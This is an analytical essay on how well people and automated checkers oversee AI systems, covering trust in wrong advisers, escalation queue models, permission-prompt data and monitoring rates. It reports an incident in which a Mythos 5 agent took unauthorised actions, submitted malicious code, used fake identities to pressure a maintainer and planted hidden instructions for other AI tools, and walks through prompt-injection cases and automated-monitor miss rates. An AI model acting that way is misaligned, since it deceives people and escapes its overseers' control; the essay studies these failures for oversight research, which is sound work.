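Recent experiments with language models suggest that people need to know the right answers before they adjust to a bad adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 difficult questions with two possible answers each. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the main comparison, the model's early conversations argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one.

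When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the model's track record made no difference in that condition. Participants tended to rely heavily on the model at first and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

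The bad model was bad from the start, so this experiment tested whether people learn that an adviser is unreliable, not whether they notice it getting worse. A reviewer who has used a good system for a year has more reason to keep trusting it. However, Jones and colleagues chose questions that most people find hard (average accuracy in a preliminary test was 47%), and an expert who can check the answers herself depends less on feedback.

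People may adjust too slowly even with feedback. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people revised their estimates of an AI system's accuracy less than the evidence justified. This makes people slow to lose trust when the system fails and to regain it when the system improves. A reviewer who has reviewed 390 cases might therefore have enough evidence of a decline and still not believe that the system has become less accurate.

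A sudden drop in quality can cause lasting harm even if people adjust. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed public data from several experiments, including one in which the quality of chess advice fell abruptly. Players' performance dropped sharply and then only partly recovered. Only ten trials followed the drop, so players might have recovered further with more time. The incomplete recovery also doesn't prove that they kept trusting the advice, because a weak player who rejects a bad suggestion still has to find a good move.

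Warning reviewers to trust AI less doesn't fully solve the problem. In data on judgments about art, Liu found that participants who were less misled by wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. In another experiment, on logical reasoning, a tutorial helped people assess their own performance more accurately but did not improve their results when the AI was wrong.

### Escalating more cases during drift

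An organisation that does notice a decline can send more cases to human reviewers, but if they are already busy, the extra cases lengthen the queue. *Operating Imperfect AI*, by Ziyao Wang and Svetlozar Rachev, presents a mathematical model of this conflict.

Each task arrives with a risk score s between 0 and 1. The system either decides the task itself or escalates it to a pool of reviewers. Two things describe the state of the operation: the backlog q, which is the number of tasks waiting or under review, and the reliability θ, which is either normal or in some degree of drift. The best policy is to escalate a task if

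c(s, θ) ≥ c_h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)].

Here c(s, θ) is the expected cost of an error if the system decides alone, c_h is the direct cost of a review, and V is the expected total of all future costs from a given state. The part in square brackets is the cost of the delay caused by adding one more task to the queue. Since the cost of an error rises with the risk score, the rule sends every task that scores above a threshold to a person.

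As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, delay does more harm when the backlog is longer, so the threshold rises with the backlog. Drift lowers the threshold by increasing the expected harm from error at any given score, but it also causes more escalations, which crowd the queue and push the threshold back up. Wang and Rachev's proof that the threshold falls during drift assumes that the added risk outweighs the added crowding.

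The paper's numerical example shows how the two forces combine. It sets the penalty for an error at 50s² in normal operation and 100s² during drift, and the penalty for a review at 2. The table gives the resulting thresholds for two illustrative delay penalties, along with the share of tasks escalated under the paper's distribution of risk scores.

| Price of delay | Normal threshold | Tasks escalated | Drift threshold | Tasks escalated |
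|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reviewers free) | 0.20 | 66% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 6 (long queue) | 0.40 | 23% | 0.28 | 46% |

When the queue is long, the system escalates fewer tasks during drift (46%) than it would in normal operation with reviewers available (66%). So even the best response to drift may leave out many tasks that a less busy team would have checked.

An organisation can limit this by setting a maximum acceptable cost of error for the tasks that the system decides alone. Tasks above a certain score then have to go to a person, however long the queue is. Let λ_min(θ) be the rate at which these mandatory reviews arrive in each reliability state, and π_θ the share of time spent in that state. With m reviewers who each finish μ tasks per unit of time, the operation can be both safe and stable if

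Σ π_θ λ_min(θ) < mμ.

If the left side is larger, then under any policy either the queue grows without limit or the system decides some tasks alone that should have gone to a person. Changing the threshold can't solve this, so the organisation has to add reviewers or accept fewer tasks.

### Problems in the numerical results

Wang and Rachev also simulated a content moderation service that receives ten tasks a minute. They compared a fixed threshold, a policy that responds only to the backlog, and the policy they calculated to be optimal, which also responds to drift.

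| | Fixed threshold | Responds to backlog | Responds to backlog and drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 58.37 | 27.00 | 26.05 |
| Average number of tasks in the queue | 0.22 | 5.78 | 6.14 |
| Severe error rate | 40.85% | 4.65% | 2.54% |

Almost all of the headline 55% cost saving comes from responding to the backlog. Knowing about the drift reduced the cost by only another 3.5%, though it nearly halved the severe error rate.

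However, the results are not reliable enough to use as estimates. The paper gives the reviewers' combined capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 tasks each can handle only 6. It says the fixed policy builds up massive queues, but the table shows almost none. By Little's law, an average of 0.22 tasks with the reviewers means the fixed policy escalated less than 3% of tasks.

A better fixed threshold would have been a fairer comparison. With the stated costs and a capacity of 6, escalating the riskiest 40% of tasks would cost about 24 a minute. If the table also gives costs per minute, as the figure for the fixed policy suggests, this rule costs less than the supposedly optimal one. That shouldn't be possible, so the simulation probably contains an error or differs from its description. The condition for safe and stable operation does not depend on these figures.

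### One reviewer during a drift

If a reviewer can handle 15 cases an hour and normally receives 10, she is busy two-thirds of the time, and the average case waits 8 minutes. Suppose the model then drifts and the organisation lowers its escalation threshold, which raises escalations to 16 an hour. She falls behind by at least one case an hour. After 30 hours of work, at least 30 cases are waiting, and a new one waits about two hours. Once the drift ends, she can clear five more cases an hour than arrive, so catching up takes another six hours.

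The organisation could raise the threshold again until only 12 cases an hour reach the reviewer. She could then keep up, but four cases an hour that require human review under the organisation's own safety rule would go through unreviewed. Two reviewers could handle all 16 cases an hour, with an average wait of less than two minutes.

Under Wang and Rachev's condition, the single reviewer is enough as long as drift is present less than five-sixths of the time, because the long-run average arrival rate then stays below 15. But if one drift lasted 300 working hours, at least 300 cases, or 20 hours of work, would be waiting by the end, even if a long quiet period followed. An operation can therefore meet the condition and still have waits that are far too long for any case with a short intervention window.

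### Unknown drift and imperfect reviewers

The model assumes the organisation always knows whether the system is drifting. In the simulation, drift lasts five minutes on average. The five reviewers together can complete six reviews a minute, so they would need 65 minutes to collect the 390 reviews from the earlier example. By then, the average drift would have been over for an hour.

Wang and Rachev suggest using statistical tests to detect changes in the system's inputs. Such tests can give a warning before reviewers notice a problem, but they will miss a decline in accuracy caused by a provider's update if the inputs stay the same. They can also raise an alarm when the inputs change in ways that don't affect it.

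If nobody knows about the drift, the threshold stays where it was. Unless the risk scores rise, the reviewer still receives 10 cases an hour and keeps up easily, but more wrong decisions go out without review. Responding to a problem can overload the queue, so a short queue may mean that the organisation hasn't noticed one.

The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which Wang and Rachev acknowledge as a limitation. If a reviewer catches only a share d of the errors, escalating a case avoids only that share of the expected cost. The rule becomes

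d × c(s, θ) ≥ c_h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)].

If drift doubles the harm from errors but also halves the reviewer's catch rate, the two effects cancel out. There is then no reason to lower the threshold if delay is as harmful as before. The catch rate could fall this much if the errors are of a kind the reviewer has learned not to expect, or if the extra cases tire her, as in Turan's simulation.

When reviewers miss some errors, checking every decision may not keep wrong decisions within an acceptable limit. Suppose an organisation tolerates one wrong decision per 100, and drift raises the model's error rate to 5%. If reviewers check every case and catch half of the errors, they still let through 2.5 wrong decisions per 100. Hiring more people to review at the same standard won't bring that within the limit, so the organisation would have to improve the reviews, repair the model or go back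 to an earlier version.

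## Review when someone is trying to deceive the reviewer

An attacker can choose errors that reviewers tend to miss, whereas drift changes a model's errors by accident. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects overall, but fixed the hardest one in only 1 of 12 cases. The average is a reasonable guide if all six kinds of defect occur by chance, but if someone planted only the hardest kind, reviewers might catch about 8%.

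An attacker can also choose how an error looks and when it arrives. Accidental errors are sometimes obvious, such as a blank field or an absurd total, but an attacker can make an error look routine. Timing matters because reviewers' attention varies, and Anthropic's testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Reviewers would therefore be less likely to catch an attack that arrived late.

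Attackers can also try again, so what a reviewer does after catching a hostile submission matters almost as much as her catch rate. Suppose she stops 90% of hostile submissions and judges each one independently. If an attacker sends ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the reviewer blocks the sender after the first catch, the chance falls to 10%, because nothing gets through unless the first submission does.

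Researchers have paid little attention to how people respond to such attacks. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an AI system err. They found only nine that dealt seriously with the people who use the system, although their keyword and similarity filters may have missed some.

Fan and colleagues point out that an attack that fools an AI system can still fail if a person rejects the result. They argue that people check less carefully after a system has been accurate for a while, so they can then miss a serious error. But if an attack causes obvious errors, people soon stop relying on the system, and the attack can no longer influence them. In their simulation, more frequent attacks were not always more effective. The simulation had no human participants, but it gives a reason to expect hostile errors to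 be rare, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare errors.

### A deceived agent and a deceived reviewer

In a prompt injection, the attacker deceives the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and hidden text on a web page leads it to propose emailing her passport scan to a stranger. The agent may accurately explain why it proposed this, for instance that it found a request for identification on the hotel's page. The user can still stop the action if the approval prompt shows what the agent will send and to whom, because she knows she asked only for prices.

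The explanation that comes with an action can also mislead the reviewer. The agent might describe the email as a price enquiry, either because an attacker has corrupted the explanation or because the agent produces deceptive text. Approval prompts can also misstate the action, and reading them carefully doesn't help. The reviewer needs a record of the action from a source that neither the agent nor the attacker controls.

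*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that people are essential for defending against the first kind of deception because only the user knows what she wants. A language model that checks the agent has to infer her intent from instructions that are often vague, and it may be misled by the same hostile text as the agent. But vague instructions also make review harder for people. A user who told the agent to follow whatever a document says may find it hard to decide whether she has authorised a surprising action.

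Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined ask users to approve actions as the agent works. This shows what developers chose to build, not how many attacks users stop. They also wrote that, as of April 2026, no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That no longer describes the field well, since Claude Code now starts many sessions in auto mode.

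### Advice designed to mislead

None of the experiments described so far gave reviewers false arguments for a harmful action. The closest are the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which a language model acting as an adviser argued for right or wrong answers. The researchers told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

In the first two experiments, with 251 psychology students, the model built up a good, mixed or bad record on the first four questions. On the fifth, which participants had felt unsure about, it always argued against their answer and was right about half the time. The table shows how often it changed their minds on that question.

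| Model's record on the first four questions | Participants learned the right answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of participants in the first experiment would have switched anyway, because they were close to guessing. Even so, people who had just seen the model give four wrong answers in a row followed it more often than chance would predict.

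A third experiment, with 420 students, shows how much argument adds. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with most confidence (95% on average), and the model always gave the wrong answer. When it only stated that answer, 17% of participants switched to it, compared with 42% when it could argue in conversation. A reviewer may therefore be worse at catching a harmful action when the agent argues for it. This is consistent with the finding by Hossain and colleagues that more information raised catch rates, because their screens showed the user's instructions and a record of the agent's actions, not arguments meant to persuade.

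Participants also couldn't tell deception from error. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong model rated it 5.7 out of 7 for having made mistakes and 5.9 for having been told to mislead them. A reviewer needs to know the difference because she can correct a mistake and carry on, while deception is a reason to stop the agent and recheck what she has already approved.

Knowing the subject seems to give some protection. The first question was always one that participants felt confident about, and the model had no record to go by yet. Across the first two experiments, the model changed the minds of 84% of the participants it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where participants felt unsure, it was no more persuasive when it was right. Professionals checking their own systems know more about them than these students knew about physics and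 probability, but a reviewer working outside her expertise may be in much the same position as the students.

Older experiments also found that false explanations can mislead people. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) altered the explanations of a text classifier's decisions and found that the altered versions could fool the 200 participants. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) bases the finding in its title on 1,192 people's ratings of true and false news headlines. The explanations in that study came from GPT-3, which is far weaker at writing than current models.

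### How far persuasion in debate bears on review

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and the University of Oxford have measured how persuasive newer models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy questions. Elite competitive debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader.

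These figures can't be converted into a catch rate for reviewers, because a reviewer can often open the file or run the code, while a policy question usually has no answer that a person can look up. The participants also had no duty to look for faults. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system might persuade the people who audit it, but they did not test this.

They found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims, whether or not they were true. The AI systems made about 37 per conversation. At one minute per claim, a reviewer would need about 37 minutes to check a conversation that typically lasted 14. A busy reviewer would have to take most of the claims on trust.

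When the researchers limited the AI systems to messages about as long as a debater's, sent at the same pace, the systems made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Organisations could try limiting the length of agents' explanations, but nobody has tested whether this helps reviewers, and a short explanation can still be false.

The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. That decline would be of little help to a reviewer, since an approved action usually takes effect at once.

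### A maintainer who refused malicious code

In July 2026, an agent tried and failed to deceive reviewers during a test that was not about persuasion. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so conditions differed from public use. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

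In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody had instructed it to deceive people. It also planted hidden instructions to mislead other people's AI tools. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's summary says that a maintainer caught the code, but a computer science student, Sinan Can Demir, had raised the alarm. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries his Reuters interview, reports that two accounts answered his public warning with detailed arguments that he was wrong. He thought the agent was a human hacker. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the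 code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

Unlike many of the students in the advice experiments, Demir had a way to settle the argument. He ran the code, which gave him evidence that didn't depend on which account sounded more convincing. He and the maintainer also had time, because a proposed change to an open-source project does nothing until a maintainer accepts it. A developer who answers an approval prompt in the middle of her own work has less opportunity to run a separate test.

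It is unclear whether the maintainer would have rejected the code without the warning. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One success can't establish how often reviewers catch deception, but it shows that people can withstand sustained pressure from a capable model when they can test its claims.

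### Automated checks against prompt injection

A larger test exposed automated approvers to hostile material. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run prompt injections against Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. An attack succeeded if the agent took an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as sending out sensitive data. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the auto-review mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check.

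| System | Attacks that succeeded without the automated approver | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review mode) |

The zero result is weak evidence of how well auto mode works as a checker, because the Claude models almost never carried out the hidden instructions even without it. The Codex results are more informative. Auto-review cut successful attacks from about 137 in 720 to 42, a reduction of roughly 70%.

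Zero successes in 720 attempts does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If all the attempts were independent, the rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 0.4%. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are much alike. Counting only the scenarios raises the upper limit to about 4%.

Anthropic paid for the test and published the results in the post promoting auto mode. But Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic the scenarios beforehand, and it had developed the attacks against an older Claude model that is not in the results. The test excluded the safeguards built into the two companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

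No human reviewer took part, so the test can't show whether a person would have stopped more or fewer of these attacks. The 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers doesn't answer that question either, because the dangerous commands they reviewed were plainly visible and came with no attempt to deceive.

Automated checkers do worse on attacks written to expose their weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Developers can therefore improve an automated checker once they know how it fails, but the 7% applies only to the attacks Apollo thought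 to write.

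## What records from working systems show

The largest collections of records on human review come from coding agents and cover millions of approvals, refusals and interruptions. Most of these collections do not show which approved actions were harmful.

### Prompts and plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Anthropic does not say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

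Users seem far more demanding of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks than of its single commands. They reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) offers a possible explanation from interviews with 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put effort into planning because they found a design easier to correct than finished code, and because many tasks have several workable solutions and they wanted a particular one.

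This makes the 39% a poor measure of how many errors people catch, since a developer can reject a sound plan because she prefers another. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't built anything yet. Reviewing plans may still be a better use of a reviewer's attention, because one plan can cover dozens of commands and shows what they are for. But approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked how developers reviewed finished work and found that many relied on the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. A reviewer who does this will miss any step where the agent departed from the plan.

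### How developers decide what to approve

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Forty-eight per cent said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

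Seventy-seven per cent of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% do the same for unexpected requests. Almost all are more willing to let an agent read something than change it. A high approval rate can therefore include some careful decisions. For example, a developer who quickly approves 95 harmless requests, spends a minute on each of the other five and refuses three of them has an approval rate of 97%.

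Rationing works only if the developer can recognise a risky request at a glance. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected. In the full survey of 115 people, 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. People may also overestimate how careful they are, given that the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people unusually interested in permissions.

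### Switching the prompts off

The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. These figures predate August, when auto mode became the usual starting mode.

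A narrow rule can improve review by removing prompts for harmless commands, so the remaining prompts get more attention. A rule that allows every Python command also removes prompts for dangerous ones. Bypassing the checks isn't always careless. Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. In a disposable sandbox with no passwords or customer data, a harmful command may do little damage. Anthropic does not report how many of the bypassed sessions ran in a sandbox.

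Records of automated checks are just as hard to interpret. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tempted to bypass the prompts. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included at least one denial. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the denials could be largely false alarms. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions each would include a denial. Only a check of Gusto's denied actions would show how many were false alarms.

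### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom but also interrupt it more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops.

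Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change in the kind of oversight. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

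A rough calculation shows how much the change of mode would have to explain. Suppose that each mode has a constant interruption rate and that all sessions have equally many turns. If *m* is the rate with manual approval and *a* the rate with auto-approval, then

0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5% and 0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%.

The solution is *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%, so unless users interrupt auto-approved turns about twenty times as often as manual ones, something else contributed to the rise. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The most experienced users may also have worked differently from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

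Users seem to have interrupted the agent mostly to steer its work. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the published categories is about stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done so. These categories cover only about two-thirds of the interruptions.

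Many developers do not seem to watch agents closely either. Those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored agents in real time, and instead noticed trouble through signs such as an unusually long run. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. These findings are compatible, because a developer who checks occasionally can still see that the agent has chosen the wrong approach. Occasional checks are enough to correct a design mistake, but a deletion takes effect at once, and the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds. Replacing approval with occasional interruption therefore seems to reduce oversight of irreversible actions, not just change its form.

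Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to review individually. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its API, the interface that other companies use to build agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so an agent that asked for approval only for those would prompt a person about eight times per thousand actions. But the agent would have to recognise them beforehand, and Claude was judging the actions after the fact with limited knowledge of the systems involved.

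### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The most direct comparison of harm under human and automated approval uses Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live customer database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

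The result confirms that manual approval lets some serious harm through. It doesn't establish that auto mode causes less harm, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. The table gives a hypothetical example in which the two modes are equally harmful and the pipeline flags every harmful session.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
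| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 100 | 100 |
| Sessions flagged | 1,587 | 4,167 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The pipeline would produce the published percentages if it flagged 2.6 times as many auto mode sessions. It might flag more of them if they ran longer and contained more actions that looked suspicious. The opposite bias is also possible and would hide part of auto mode's advantage. The share of sessions flagged in each mode would help settle this, but Anthropic does not publish it.

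Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and those who do have more opportunity to damage those systems in manual sessions. But manual approval may attract cautious people, which would make it look safer than it is. The grading is uncertain too, because a model judged what each user had asked for, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions it graded. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The flagged sessions can't be used to test that claim because they don't show which users were careful.

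### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints cover more products. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 reports dated February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. An AI agent did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked its work.

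User review was identified as a contributing cause in 105 reports, or 36%. Eighty of these involve automatic approval and 31 involve prompts that gave users too little information, with six reports in both groups. In one case, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that task, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

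Better review would not necessarily have prevented 36% of the problems, because some of the people who approved actions automatically might have approved the same ones after reading them. The reports also leave out cases where review worked, since few people file a complaint about an action they refused. The extra risk of automatic approval can't be calculated without knowing how often people used it safely. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed, but two-thirds of the reports concern other products.

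Where the reports record when users noticed the damage, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The cases that users never noticed come from security researchers and typically involve stolen passwords or keys. The true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher, because people can't report what they haven't seen. Reading the agent's own account would often not have helped, because the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

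### When output doubles

The study by He and colleagues has some of the best company records on finished code. It covers 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output, and their pull requests rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but the rates of later reversals and fixes stayed flat.

Even if the fault rate stays the same, the number of faulty changes grows with volume. If a company completes 1,000 pull requests a month and reverses 2% of them, it reverses 20. At 2,090 pull requests and the same rate, it reverses about 42. The additional faults may affect customers even if the average change is as good as before.

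The records also can't show whether human review became less effective. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or the code may have contained fewer errors. It is also possible that more defects remain undiscovered. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it, and they had to review it again after each correction. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. If reviewers do this, a defect that the tests miss can also pass review.

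### Safety review inside AI companies

AI companies also use agents for their own research, and automated monitors check most of that activity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), published by Apollo Research in November, estimates from the companies' own reports that less than 0.01% of this activity reaches dedicated human safety review. OpenAI's reporting implies that its monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding agents' runs.

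Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' runs) a week, or one to two in every thousand. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculated a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts. People review about 50 of them, or one in every one to two million.

These numbers cover specialised safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They don't count engineers who read an agent's code or interrupt it during ordinary work. They therefore don't establish the broader claim in the paper's summary that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity.

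A tiny share also doesn't prove that review is poor. If agents did twice as much harmless work, the share would halve even though the reviewers stopped just as much harm. How well the automated filters choose the 50 transcripts from the 100,000 flagged matters more. People may see nearly all the serious cases if the filters choose well, but otherwise may never see the worst ones. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review that follow the flags.

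The low number of reviews would matter most in an emergency. At 50 reviews a week, clearing 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up. Even when review starts quickly, stopping the system can take much longer. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run.

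### Denials at an insurer

Formal human review can take very little time in fields outside software, such as health insurance. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) uses internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe how the American insurer handled certain claims. An algorithm looked for mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the test or treatment, and company doctors signed off the resulting denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

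At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At the four minutes per case that the Los Angeles court attorneys spend, the same denials would take 20,000 hours. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. The algorithm matched codes according to fixed criteria and was much simpler than a language model, but the doctors were in the same position as anyone who approves a machine's decisions.

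The time records are strong evidence that the doctors did not examine each patient's file, because nobody can open and read one in 1.2 seconds. The records don't show how many denials were wrong, since a mismatch between codes can be a good reason not to pay. Appeals don't show this either, since many patients, according to former employees, would pay the bill rather than appeal. A wrong denial could therefore easily stay in the records as a correct one.

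### Estimating the errors nobody caught

An organisation can learn more from its own records if it rechecks a random sample of approved items. Suppose that users answer 10,000 permission prompts and refuse 300. A security team examines the refusals and finds that 10 of the actions were harmful. It then rechecks a random 300 of the 9,700 approved actions and finds no harm. With 95% confidence, this shows only that users approved no more than 95 harmful actions. Users may therefore have caught anywhere from about 10% of the harmful actions (10 of 105) to all of them.

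If the team rechecks 3,000 approved actions and still finds no harm, the upper limit on missed harmful actions falls to 8. The catch rate is then at least 10 out of 18, or 56%. The recheck takes 50 hours at one minute per action, and a system with rarer harm would need a larger sample. Checking only the refusals would be much quicker, but it would show only false alarms and caught errors, not missed ones.

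The calculation also assumes that the second check finds every harmful action. The team can see what happened afterwards, so it may know more than the user did, but it may not know what the user wanted. If it misses the same errors as the user, it will overestimate the catch rate. Checking each item several times independently, as in the Los Angeles court audit, reduces this problem but multiplies the work.

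## Testing reviewers with planted errors during normal work

Rechecking approved items takes a long time when harm is rare, and the second check can miss the same errors as the first. Planted errors avoid both problems because the organisation decides how many to add and knows where they are.

### How to plant an error

Suppose a shop's AI system drafts decisions on refund requests, and a reviewer has to approve each draft before the shop pays. The shop wants to know how many wrong refunds she stops.

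The test team first chooses realistic errors. The best ones are mistakes the system has made before, such as granting a refund after the deadline. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, also suggests replaying near misses from past work. The errors must be serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anyone would notice them.

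The team then replaces a sound draft with a faulty one at a random point in the ordinary queue. The reviewer may know that the shop plants errors, but not when. The faulty draft has to look like every other draft, since a missing reference number would reveal the test.

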